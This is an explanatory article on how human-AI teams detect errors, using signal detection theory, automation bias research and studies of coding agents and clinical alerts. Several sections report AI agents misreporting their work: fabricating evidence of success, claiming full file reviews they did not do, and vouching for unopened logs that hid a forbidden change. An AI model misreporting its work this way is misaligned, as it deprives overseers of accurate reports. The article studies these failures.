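# How human-machine teams detect their own errors, and why they often fail to

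## Errors, detection and trust in a human-machine team

A human-machine team is a person and an automated system, such as an AI model, whose outputs together determine the result of a task. A driver using a satellite navigation unit is a small example. AP's *Tourists in Italy miss island due to GPS unit typo* (2009) describes a Swedish couple who set out for the island of Capri, misspelled the name on their GPS unit and ended up some 400 miles away in Carpi, an industrial town in the north. There they asked the tourist office how to reach the Blue Grotto, a sea cave on Capri. The unit had correctly plotted a route to the place they had typed. A town hall spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *GPS typo leads couple 400 miles off course*, pointed out that Capri is an island and that the couple never wondered why they hadn't crossed a bridge or taken a boat.

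In the Carpi case, the person made the error. The machine can err too, as when an outdated map sends a driver down a road that closed last year. Sometimes both act sensibly but understand the task differently. Suppose a manager asks an AI model to remove the duplicates from a customer list. The model deletes the second of any two entries with the same surname and address, which is a fair reading of the request. But the manager meant people who had been entered twice, and now a father and son who live together are listed as one customer. The manager and the model lacked what is usually called a shared mental model, the term Tong (2026) uses in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*. It means an overlap in how the members of a team understand the task, the equipment, one another's abilities and who does what.

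Joint error detection happens when either party notices that the shared task has gone wrong, or when comparing the two reveals it. The team must then work out what caused the error (diagnosis) and fix it (correction). The couple who misspelled Capri might have noticed that the sea was missing and blamed a closed bridge. To get to Capri, they also had to realize that the spelling was wrong and retype it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the job of overseeing an AI system similarly. The overseer needs access to the relevant cues, and has to detect them and interpret them correctly. Intervening then requires authority, skill and an action that is still feasible. A nurse who knows that a pump's dose is wrong but isn't allowed to change the setting has detected the error but can't correct it.

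Many experiments do not separate these steps. If the only possible answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", a person who rejects the machine's wrong answer has also given the right one. In a contract or a computer program, however, someone can sense that a passage has an error but change the wrong line.

### Signal detection theory

Noticing an error means judging uncertain evidence, and the standard account of such judgments is signal detection theory. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic receivers that picked radio signals out of noise, and psychologists soon extended it to human observers. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock stress in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* that the theory applies to a person, a machine or the two combined, so all three can be measured the same way.

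Signal detection theory assumes that a signal is either present or absent and that the observer answers yes or no. For a person checking a machine's work, the signal is an error. Flagging an error is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging correct work is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection. Two rates summarize all four outcomes: the hit rate H, which is the share of errors flagged, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of correct items flagged.

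Now imagine that every item gives the checker some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Real errors give more on average, but the two groups overlap: some errors look fine and some true statements look odd. The checker flags whatever exceeds a certain level of evidence. How far apart the two groups lie is the checker's sensitivity, written d′. Where the checker draws the line is the decision threshold, or criterion, written c. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

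d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the checker cannot tell errors from correct work at all. A positive c means that the checker wants strong evidence before flagging anything.

Take two editors, each checking an AI-drafted report of 1,000 statements, 100 of them false. The first corrects 93 of the false statements but also changes 278 of the 900 true ones. The second corrects 69 and changes only 60 true ones. Their sensitivity is identical, with d′ about 2 for both. They differ only in threshold, −0.5 against +0.5. A test that counted corrected errors would rank the first editor well ahead, though that editor's version ends up with 285 faulty or needlessly altered statements and the second editor's with 91. *Measuring the Human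 Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people's skill at working with AI, makes this point about scoring: a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. Its remedy is to plant true but surprising statements beside the errors and score both sides. (It also deals with a practical nuisance. With three errors in a test, people often catch all of them, and z(1) is infinite, so testers add half a hit to the count and one to the number of errors, giving 3.5/4.)

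The best detection threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are and how often errors occur. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that a person working with a machine detector should use two thresholds, a lower one when the machine has raised an alarm and a higher one when it hasn't, which makes the pair a two-stage detector.

"Signal" can mean different things in this literature, which can mislead readers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs, so a hit is catching one. In *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a hit is following correct advice.

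### The two-by-two table

Whatever the task, if its answers are right or wrong, each case falls into one of four cells.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | Both right | Machine's error caught |
| **Person wrong** | Wrong override | Both wrong |

In a team where the person has the last word, the two most important quantities are the catch rate and the wrong-override risk. The catch rate, P(person right | machine wrong), is the share of the machine's errors for which the person's final answer is right. The wrong-override risk, P(person wrong, machine right), is how often, across all cases, the machine is right but the person's final answer is wrong. The catch rate slightly overstates how often people detect errors, because it includes cases where the person reached the right answer without suspecting the machine.

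Write m for the machine's accuracy alone, K for the catch rate and W for the wrong-override risk. The team's accuracy is then

A = m − W + (1 − m)K

The team's score is the machine's score, minus the right answers that the person changes to wrong ones, plus the errors that the person catches. The person improves on the machine only if (1 − m)K is larger than W.

An invented example shows why the overall figure is a poor guide. A machine sorts 1,000 cases and gets 800 right, and a person reviews every one. Some months later, the person relies on the machine more.

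| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right, person right | 720 | 780 |
| Machine right, person wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Machine wrong, person right | 120 | 60 |
| Machine wrong, person wrong | 80 | 140 |
| Team accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong-override risk | 8% | 2% |

The reviewer now catches half as many of the machine's errors but also changes fewer right answers to wrong ones, so a manager who tracked accuracy would see no change. In signal detection terms, the reviewer is only slightly worse at telling good output from bad, with d′ falling from 1.5 to 1.4. But the threshold has risen from 0.5 to 1.2, which means the reviewer now wants much stronger evidence before overruling the machine.

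This matters most when the machine gets worse. If it drops to 700 right answers in 1,000 and the reviewer's habits don't change, the early team's accuracy falls to 81% and the later team's to about 77%. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) likewise concludes from real data on people taking AI advice that a person's accuracy with the advice reflects reliance as well as skill, so it should change with the AI's error rate.

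Experiments have produced milder versions of this pattern. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had various kinds of support from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone (the decision criterion, c, was lower by 0.19, and by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation), so more of their mistakes were reports of themes that were not there. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation required about as much evidence as those working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. The participants were lay people who did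 ten test puzzles each, so the exact effect sizes deserve little weight.

A team can become more accurate overall while catching fewer of the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from skin cancer to fake videos. They compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall but about 12 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains on those cases outweighed the losses. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the AI's errors do.

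### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the partner, and reliance is acting on the partner's output. They usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. A clerk with forty files to clear by noon may accept every suggestion from a system they consider mediocre, and a pilot who trusts an instrument completely will still cross-check it if the checklist includes that step. So an experiment that records only whether people followed the machine measures reliance, and any claim about their trust is an inference.

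People show automation bias when they follow a machine's suggestion, or do nothing because it gives no alert, despite other available evidence that they should act differently. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts an account based on over-trust with one based on cognitive heuristics, or mental shortcuts. Which account is right affects what a remedy has to fix. If people trust the machine too much, honest information about its error rate should help. If they follow it because that takes less effort, they may already know the error rate and follow it anyway.

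Over-trust means treating the partner as more reliable than it is on the case at hand, and under-trust means treating it as less reliable. A machine that is right 95% of the time deserves a good deal of trust in general, but none on a case where the person can see that it has misread the form. Machines can also make both mistakes about people. For example, an AI model over-trusts a user when it accepts the user's false claim despite evidence against it.

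Under-trust gets less attention than over-trust, but it can cause more mistakes. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right and the person's first answer wrong in 21% of cases, and people switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer right, and people kept their answer 80% of the time. Per hundred cases, that is roughly fourteen mistakes from ignoring good advice and fewer than three from taking bad advice. However, these people had an answer of their own to defend, so the results may not hold for reviewers who see the machine's answer first.

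### From Bainbridge to the meta-analyses

People doubted that humans could check machines reliably long before AI models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and flight decks, argues that designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

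Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to take over from an automated system or to monitor it. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. On monitoring, Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Automatic alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

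Bainbridge's most serious point is that the operator is supposed to check a machine that is there because it does the job better than the operator. If the machine decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That seems right when the person has only the information that the machine has already used better. It is less convincing when the person has other information, as the couple bound for Capri did when they could see that there was no water.

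Four decades later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation). They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

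The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. If the person had the final say, as in over 95% of the systems they studied, the formula for team accuracy implies that people caught at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred in the bird task, or at least 63%. In the hotel task, it implies that they changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right, by four in every hundred. Vaccaro and colleagues speculate that people who are better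 at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

Results varied greatly between experiments, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the AI was also older and non-generative, so the finding might have been out of date, but it has held up so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI. Across 420 papers, they found nearly the same pattern, with human-AI teams doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes concern the second comparison.

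Riedl and Weidmann supply the main evidence on the other side. They modelled the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models, both far weaker than the best models of late 2026. They gained 24 percentage points with the stronger model and 16 with the weaker one, which alone scored 39% compared with the people's 55.5%. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, which copying cannot explain. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. People who received this advice did worse than people without it on every item the AI got wrong.

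## How a person notices that the machine is wrong

To catch a machine's error, a person has to look at the work, have some idea of how it should turn out, compare the two, attribute any mismatch to the machine, and act on it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a software developer who caught a mistake by a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and runs commands on its own. The developer kept getting errors about missing database tables and asked the agent to fix them. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. The developer restarted the server, got the same errors, and challenged the agent rather than blaming their own setup. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code was throwing away every database command because each one began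 with a comment.

The person catches an error only if every step succeeds, so even modest failure rates compound. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the person catches 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the machine's errors. Making one step perfect raises that only to 41%.

### How each step fails

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026) shows several of these failures. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will quit. As the instructions pointed out, the data did not record who had quit, so participants had to construct a plausible stand-in. Left to itself, the agent computed one from some of the columns and then predicted it from the same columns. A model built this way looks at least 90% accurate, but it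 has only recovered the agent's own formula.

Some people never checked the machine's output. One experienced data scientist handed the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," they explained.

Checking a machine's output doesn't help much unless the checker knows what to expect. The designer who trusted AI least of all the participants read the agent's output diligently but admitted they "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". Their work scored 38% for validity. Distrust led this person to check the output, but they had nothing to compare it with. The same holds when a machine does the checking. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI model read the partial logs of coding agents and judged whether each run had already failed beyond recovery. It recognized 18% of the failures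 when it knew only the task's name and 29% when it also knew the task's main requirements. For runs that had gone wrong because the agent ignored a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%.

A person can also know what to expect, see evidence that contradicts it, and never compare the two. Fifteen of the participants trained a model, and 11 of those models had the circular flaw. None of the 11 people noticed, though four were experts by the study's measure, and near-perfect accuracy in predicting who will quit ought to look suspicious to a data scientist.

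When an AI tool draws the wrong diagram, users often can't tell whether the tool failed or their request was unclear, as Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Someone who blames their own wording will rephrase the request and learn nothing about the tool. People also sometimes blame the machine when their own expectation is wrong, and so override a correct output.

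Acting on a noticed error also takes time and effort. In the cases that Yang and colleagues collected, dealing with a false or unsupported claim took, on average, 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time, not counting the user's own time. A busy person may reasonably decide to let a small error go.

### The signals and their blind spots

A mismatch can come from several places, and each has a cost and a kind of error it cannot reveal.

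| Signal | Cost | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the person's own knowledge | Little at the time, but years of learning beforehand | Those outside the person's knowledge, and mistaken beliefs the person shares |
| Inconsistency within the output, or between repeated answers | Close reading, or several more runs | Mistakes the machine makes consistently |
| Conflict with raw data or logs | Time, access and the skill to read them | Faults in the data itself, and actions that left no trace |
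| Later outcomes | Delay, and any harm in the meantime | Those whose results nobody sees or traces back |
| The machine's stated confidence or account of its work | Almost nothing | Those the machine has missed or does not report |

People notice an error most quickly when they already know something that contradicts it. The couple in Carpi needed only to remember that Capri is an island. In the study by Ma and colleagues, four of seven experts could explain after the session what information their model used, compared with one of ten novices. But people have to use their knowledge, and three of the eight experts scored zero on the questions about their own work because they had left nearly all of it to the agent.

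Looking for contradictions works badly against early errors, because everything that follows may be consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues traced 31% of failed runs to a false premise, the most common cause they found. In one run, an agent got a message that the program sudo was missing. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, so it carefully set one up somewhere else. A reviewer who checked the folder's settings would have found them correct.

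Logs are better evidence than a summary, but someone has to know what to look for. Another agent in the same study tried to move into a project's folder, and the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. For 16 steps the log contained no error. Visible signs of error are also weak evidence of failure on their own, since they appeared in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones. But in 92% of the successful runs, agents had acted on at least one such sign before recovery became impossible, compared with only 37% of the failed runs.

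Outcomes often show whether the machine was wrong, but they come late. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the decisive mistake had occurred by step 7 and recovery was no longer possible by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically appeared around step 16. In other fields, no sign ever appears. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant on a model's advice doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

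### Eight planted defects

After building their models, the 20 professionals reviewed two documents without AI help. One was a plan for studying which employees use Copilot, an AI assistant. The other was a finished notebook, a document that mixes text, code and results, on the same subject. The instructions described both as an AI agent's work. Ma and colleagues had planted defects in the documents, so they could count the ones people missed. This is hard to do with real work, where nobody has listed the errors.

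Readers could find five of the defects in the text itself. To find the other three, they had to check a claim against the code, the numbers or the chart's axis.

| Defect | Where it shows | Caught in either document (of 20) | Caught in the notebook (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out people who never use Copilot | Text | 14 | 5 |
| Measures use in only one way | Text | 12 | 8 |
| Compares departments but not job levels | Text | 12 | 9 |
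| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | Text | 5 | 2 |
| Shows correlations to stakeholders as a bar chart | Text | 8 | 4 |
| Chart's scale makes tiny differences look large | Evidence | 3 | 3 |
| Code does not do what the text claims | Evidence | 0 | 0 |
| Text never reports that the correlations are near zero | Evidence | 0 | 0 |

In the notebook, people caught on average 28% of the five defects in the text and 5% of the three that needed a check. Across both documents, they caught 51% of the defects in the text, but that figure can't be compared fairly with the 5%, because the defects that needed a check appeared only in the notebook.

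The most telling defect is the last one in the table, where the notebook's interpretation left out the actual result. The analysis had found correlations of about −0.005, meaning no relationship between using Copilot and time spent collaborating, but the interpretation only explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean. None of the 20 people pointed this out, although the correlations were there to see.

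The study had 20 participants from one company and only three defects of the harder kind, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The two groups of defects also differed in more than where the evidence lay. Most of the defects in the text were questionable choices of method, and participants were asked to suggest improvements for the next version, which invites comments on method. Anyone who noticed the odd scale but didn't think it worth writing down counted as having missed it. Still, the result fits the main task, where the circular flaw was also easy to miss without tracing how the agent had built the model.

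A reviewer's confidence in the work was no guide to its quality either. People who had trusted AI more beforehand were much more confident in their finished models (a correlation of 0.68), but the graders did not rate those models higher.

### Why confident errors look like correct answers

People tend to speak more fluently about subjects they know. When they don't know a subject well, they hesitate, stay vague or misuse terms, and a listener can notice. A language model produces wrong answers the same way it produces right ones, by choosing likely words one after another, so its writing can be just as fluent when its facts are wrong.

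*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) shows how little a machine's stated confidence can help a person notice its errors. The paper reports an August 2026 audit of Apple's small on-device language model, which developers can build into apps. When asked factual questions and told to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, the model gave an average rating of 98.8 but was right less than a third of the time. The ratings also did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one (a measure called AUROC) was 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss.

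Other visible features of the answers did little to reveal the errors. Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 confident short answers, 858 right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and specificity. A program trained on all 15 to separate right answers from wrong ones reached an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. For three other small models, the AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.64.

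These were short answers from small models, and no human readers took part. The grading required answers to match the expected wording closely, so it could have marked some correct ones wrong, which may have distorted the results somewhat. Readers who already know the answer will catch the error anyway, but the people asking presumably don't know it, so the finding matters for them.

The model did worst on questions about things that don't exist. It confidently answered 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, and it declined fewer than 1% of 150 comparable questions that had answers. A user who had seen it readily answer ordinary questions would have had little warning of these errors.

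Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed did work. Discarding the answers that varied cut confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3% and raised accuracy on the questions that still got an answer from 43% to 83%. The method requires several runs for every question and leaves some questions unanswered.

Other systems' ratings are inflated but still informative. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of their tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports confidence well above the success rate, but finds that the ratings still help to rank cases. When ratings are inflated but still help with ranking, a person can sensibly check the lowest-rated work first, as long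 as they don't read "90%" as nine chances in ten. Asking for a rating before the task starts may also help. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, these early estimates tended to separate successes from failures better than a review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant.

### What a report of success is worth

An agent that works for an hour usually ends with a summary, and many people read little else. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,794 runs by seven AI models on command-line programming tasks, of which 1,184 failed. For each failure, they marked the step after which the agent never recovered. The agent stopped soon after that step in 18% of the failed runs and carried on in the other 82%, most often running checks that could no longer change the result or repairing the wrong problem. They identified this step in hindsight, so an agent that carried on was not necessarily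 ignoring evidence. But in 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, and 84% of those fabrications began at or after that step.

These counts give a rough estimate of how reliable a report of success was. Suppose all 610 successful runs ended with such a report. About 308 failed runs involved fabricated success, so at most 610 of 918 reports, or 66%, were correct. That is better than the 34% success rate across all runs, but about a third of the reports were still wrong, and more if other agents claimed success in good faith and were mistaken. The models in the study date from 2025. A more capable model's reports are more reliable even if it is no more honest, because it fails less often.

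Newer models still overstate what they have done. When Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real programming sessions against the records, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files. They counted a file as opened if even one line of it reached the model. In 68% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In four-fifths of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

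How far to believe a report depends on which model wrote it and how much work it covers. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), models checked their teammates' logs, one of which contained a hidden, forbidden change. Two Claude models never vouched for logs they hadn't opened when they had up to four teammates, but with sixteen they vouched for unopened logs in 74% of runs and missed the hidden change. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in 6%, and two GPT models always opened every log. In the control tests, the models always reported the tampering once they opened the altered log. A person would have been better able to catch these errors by asking which logs the agent opened, and checking the answer against its record of actions, than by asking whether everything was in order.

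An agent's admission of failure is more credible than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested agents that build other agents, found nine reports that the record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record, but with so few cases, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 13%.

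### Learning where the machine fails

Nobody can check everything, so it helps to know in advance which cases the machine tends to get wrong. People build a mental model of these cases from the errors they see. How well they build it depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study how people learn to recognize when an AI is wrong. Players watched objects pass on an assembly line while an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and could decline an answer for no gain or loss. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning the pattern in Marvin's errors, which might be that it failed on small circles.

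One player lost money on a small red circle and started declining small red circles, then lost more on blue ones and learned to decline those too. After another mistake with a red one, the player worked out by about round 45 that color didn't matter, and made few mistakes from then on. Players overall did better when one rule covered Marvin's errors than when there were two, and worse when the objects had more features to track.

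Randomness in Marvin's errors did the most harm. When Marvin erred on most of the objects covered by the rule and never on others, players still improved with practice. When it also erred on 15% of the other objects, they hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's answer on those other objects now earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average instead of 4, so a cautious player had little to gain from learning the rule. The results probably also overstate people's ability to learn, because Bansal and colleagues excluded the worst-performing quarter of players, and everyone found out after each round whether they had chosen well, which happens in few jobs.

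A later experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), found a similar sensitivity to noise. Participants tried to predict an AI's decisions with the help of its explanations. When every explanation was correct, the group was doing better than chance within seven practice rounds, but when 85% were correct, it never clearly did better than chance.

People also judge AI as they would judge another person. They wouldn't ask a colleague who can't add two numbers to do the accounts. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people treat an AI's failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that the AI is bad overall. This can mislead them, because AI models fail at some easy tasks and succeed at many hard ones.

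Anthis and colleagues expected to find the same effect in how much people would pay to use an AI tool. They showed 577 people the tool's attempts at ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 after five. But people bid 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Just before bidding, participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, which may have led them to focus on the number of failures rather than on which diagrams it failed.

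Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a machine whose abilities differ from their own, as long as they can tell where those abilities end. For example, people trust a calculator's arithmetic even though it can't hold a conversation.

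## How a machine notices an error and warns the person

To find a person's error, a machine has to compare what the person did with a rule, a record, a sensor reading, a stated plan or the steps the task normally requires.

The simplest checks use fixed rules. An online form rejects 31 February as a birthday, and prescribing software warns a doctor who orders two drugs that are dangerous together. Other checks use records specific to the case. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert that compares orders for certain painkillers with the patient's genetic record, because some people inherit a slow form of the enzyme that breaks those drugs down. Some checks use sensors, as in lane-departure and blind-spot warnings, the everyday examples in *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised,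 Multi-Agent Teams* (2019). If a team has written down a plan, software can compare events with it. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) describes a system that did this for army units. One of its alerts reported that a platoon was a kilometer south of its planned route.

A machine can also detect that someone has skipped a step. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a hospital alert that tells doctors to verify which drugs a newly admitted patient was taking at home. Pharmacists and doctors share that job, and the alert also fires when a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished. The doctor is then warned about a skipped step, when the actual mistake was opening the list too early.

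Records can also be out of date. If a patient's file lists an allergy but the patient has since taken the drug safely, the allergy alert is false even if the software works correctly.

The hardest errors to catch this way are valid inputs that don't serve the person's goal. Carpi is a real town, so the couple's GPS unit accepted it as a destination. The unit could have detected the mistake only if the couple had also told it that they wanted to see the Blue Grotto.

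Language models make more kinds of checks possible because they can read ordinary notes. In Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, a tool called AI Consult reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. According to Michigan Public (2026), which reported on a later randomized trial of the tool, green means everything is OK and yellow means the AI has found a small problem. Red requires the clinician to review the case. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with it. That study assigned the tool by group rather than by visit, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Such a tool must also report the problems it finds, but language models sometimes agree with the person instead.

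### Human reactions as a sign of the machine's error

A machine usually can't compare its answer with the right one, because if it had the right one it would have given it. But it may be able to detect an error from the person's reaction. In laboratory studies, people have responded to robots' errors with their eyes, faces, voices and movements.

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, tested this in a less controlled setting. They put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as not putting a cup under the machine. In 39 interactions with 49 people, the robot made 43 errors, some unplanned. People visibly reacted to 42 of them.

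That is a hit rate of 98%, but it means little without a false-alarm rate, because the same people also smiled, talked and leaned in when nothing was wrong.

| Reaction | After an error (% of 43 errors) | Apart from errors (% of 39 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Talking | 49 | 54 |
| Leaning in | 47 | 41 |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44 | 0 |
| Laughing | 35 | 33 |
| Shocked expression | 23 | 3 |
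| Looking away | 23 | 56 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
| Freezing | 14 | 0 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable because an interaction lasted over five minutes on average, while a first reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds. Still, a robot that treated smiles as a sign of error would often stop for no reason. A person helping by hand is much better evidence of an error, but a robot that waited for it would miss more than half of its errors.

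Reactions can also come too late. People took 19 seconds on average to react, but the standard deviation was 37 seconds, so a few very slow reactions probably raised the average. In one interaction, the robot dropped the coffee capsule, moved as if inserting it, and brewed plain hot water.

Groups said something useful, beyond the fact that an error had happened, about 96% of the errors they saw, compared with 15% for people alone, who had nobody to talk to. For example, one person suggested that the robot hadn't pressed hard enough to puncture the capsule. But groups also talked far more about other things.

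A reaction shows only that the robot did something the person didn't expect. Some people thought the robot had made a mistake when it deliberately took two cups so the coffee wouldn't burn anyone. Others had seen it fail before and reacted when it succeeded. Human coders found all these reactions by watching the videos, and a program detecting them in real time would probably do worse.

Programmers tell a coding agent more directly when something is wrong. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

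Baumann and colleagues sorted the pushback into corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("it's still crashing"). Corrections help the agent most because they contain part of the diagnosis. An interruption may not explain the error at all. In one session, a user asked for a change to a project's README file, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word, so the agent could tell that it had made a mistake but not how it had misread the request. Even clear corrections don't always work, and in another session the agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation after the user had corrected it several times.

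About 15% of interruptions came when the agent had just finished a plan and was about to carry it out, although finishing a plan makes up only 0.1% of agents' actions. An error is easier to fix at that point because the agent hasn't changed any code yet.

The 46% is not the agents' error rate, because the "correction" label includes changes of mind, such as deciding to skip the tests after all. An AI model assigned the labels, and it correctly judged whether the user was pushing back in 79 of 100 prompts that people had labeled. If all its mistakes went in one direction, the true figure could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The logs also leave out sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, which may be the clearest sign of failure.

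A lack of pushback from users is weak evidence that the work is good. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, the code that users kept had 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all of it. Yet users pushed back about equally often in both. Security flaws are usually not visible when the program runs, but a misplaced button is, which may be why work on visual interfaces had one of the highest rates of pushback, at 74%. An agent that learned only from complaints would improve mainly at things people can see.

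### Why most warnings about rare errors are false

When a machine detects a possible error in a person's work, it must still determine whether to warn them. How far people can trust its warnings depends heavily on how often errors occur (the base rate).

When errors are rare, most warnings from an alarm that seems accurate can be false. Suppose a person makes one error in every 1,000 cases, and an alarm flags 95% of the errors and 5% of the correct cases. In 100,000 cases, it flags 95 of the 100 errors and 4,995 of the 99,900 correct cases. Only 95 of its 5,090 warnings, or about 1.9%, point to real errors.

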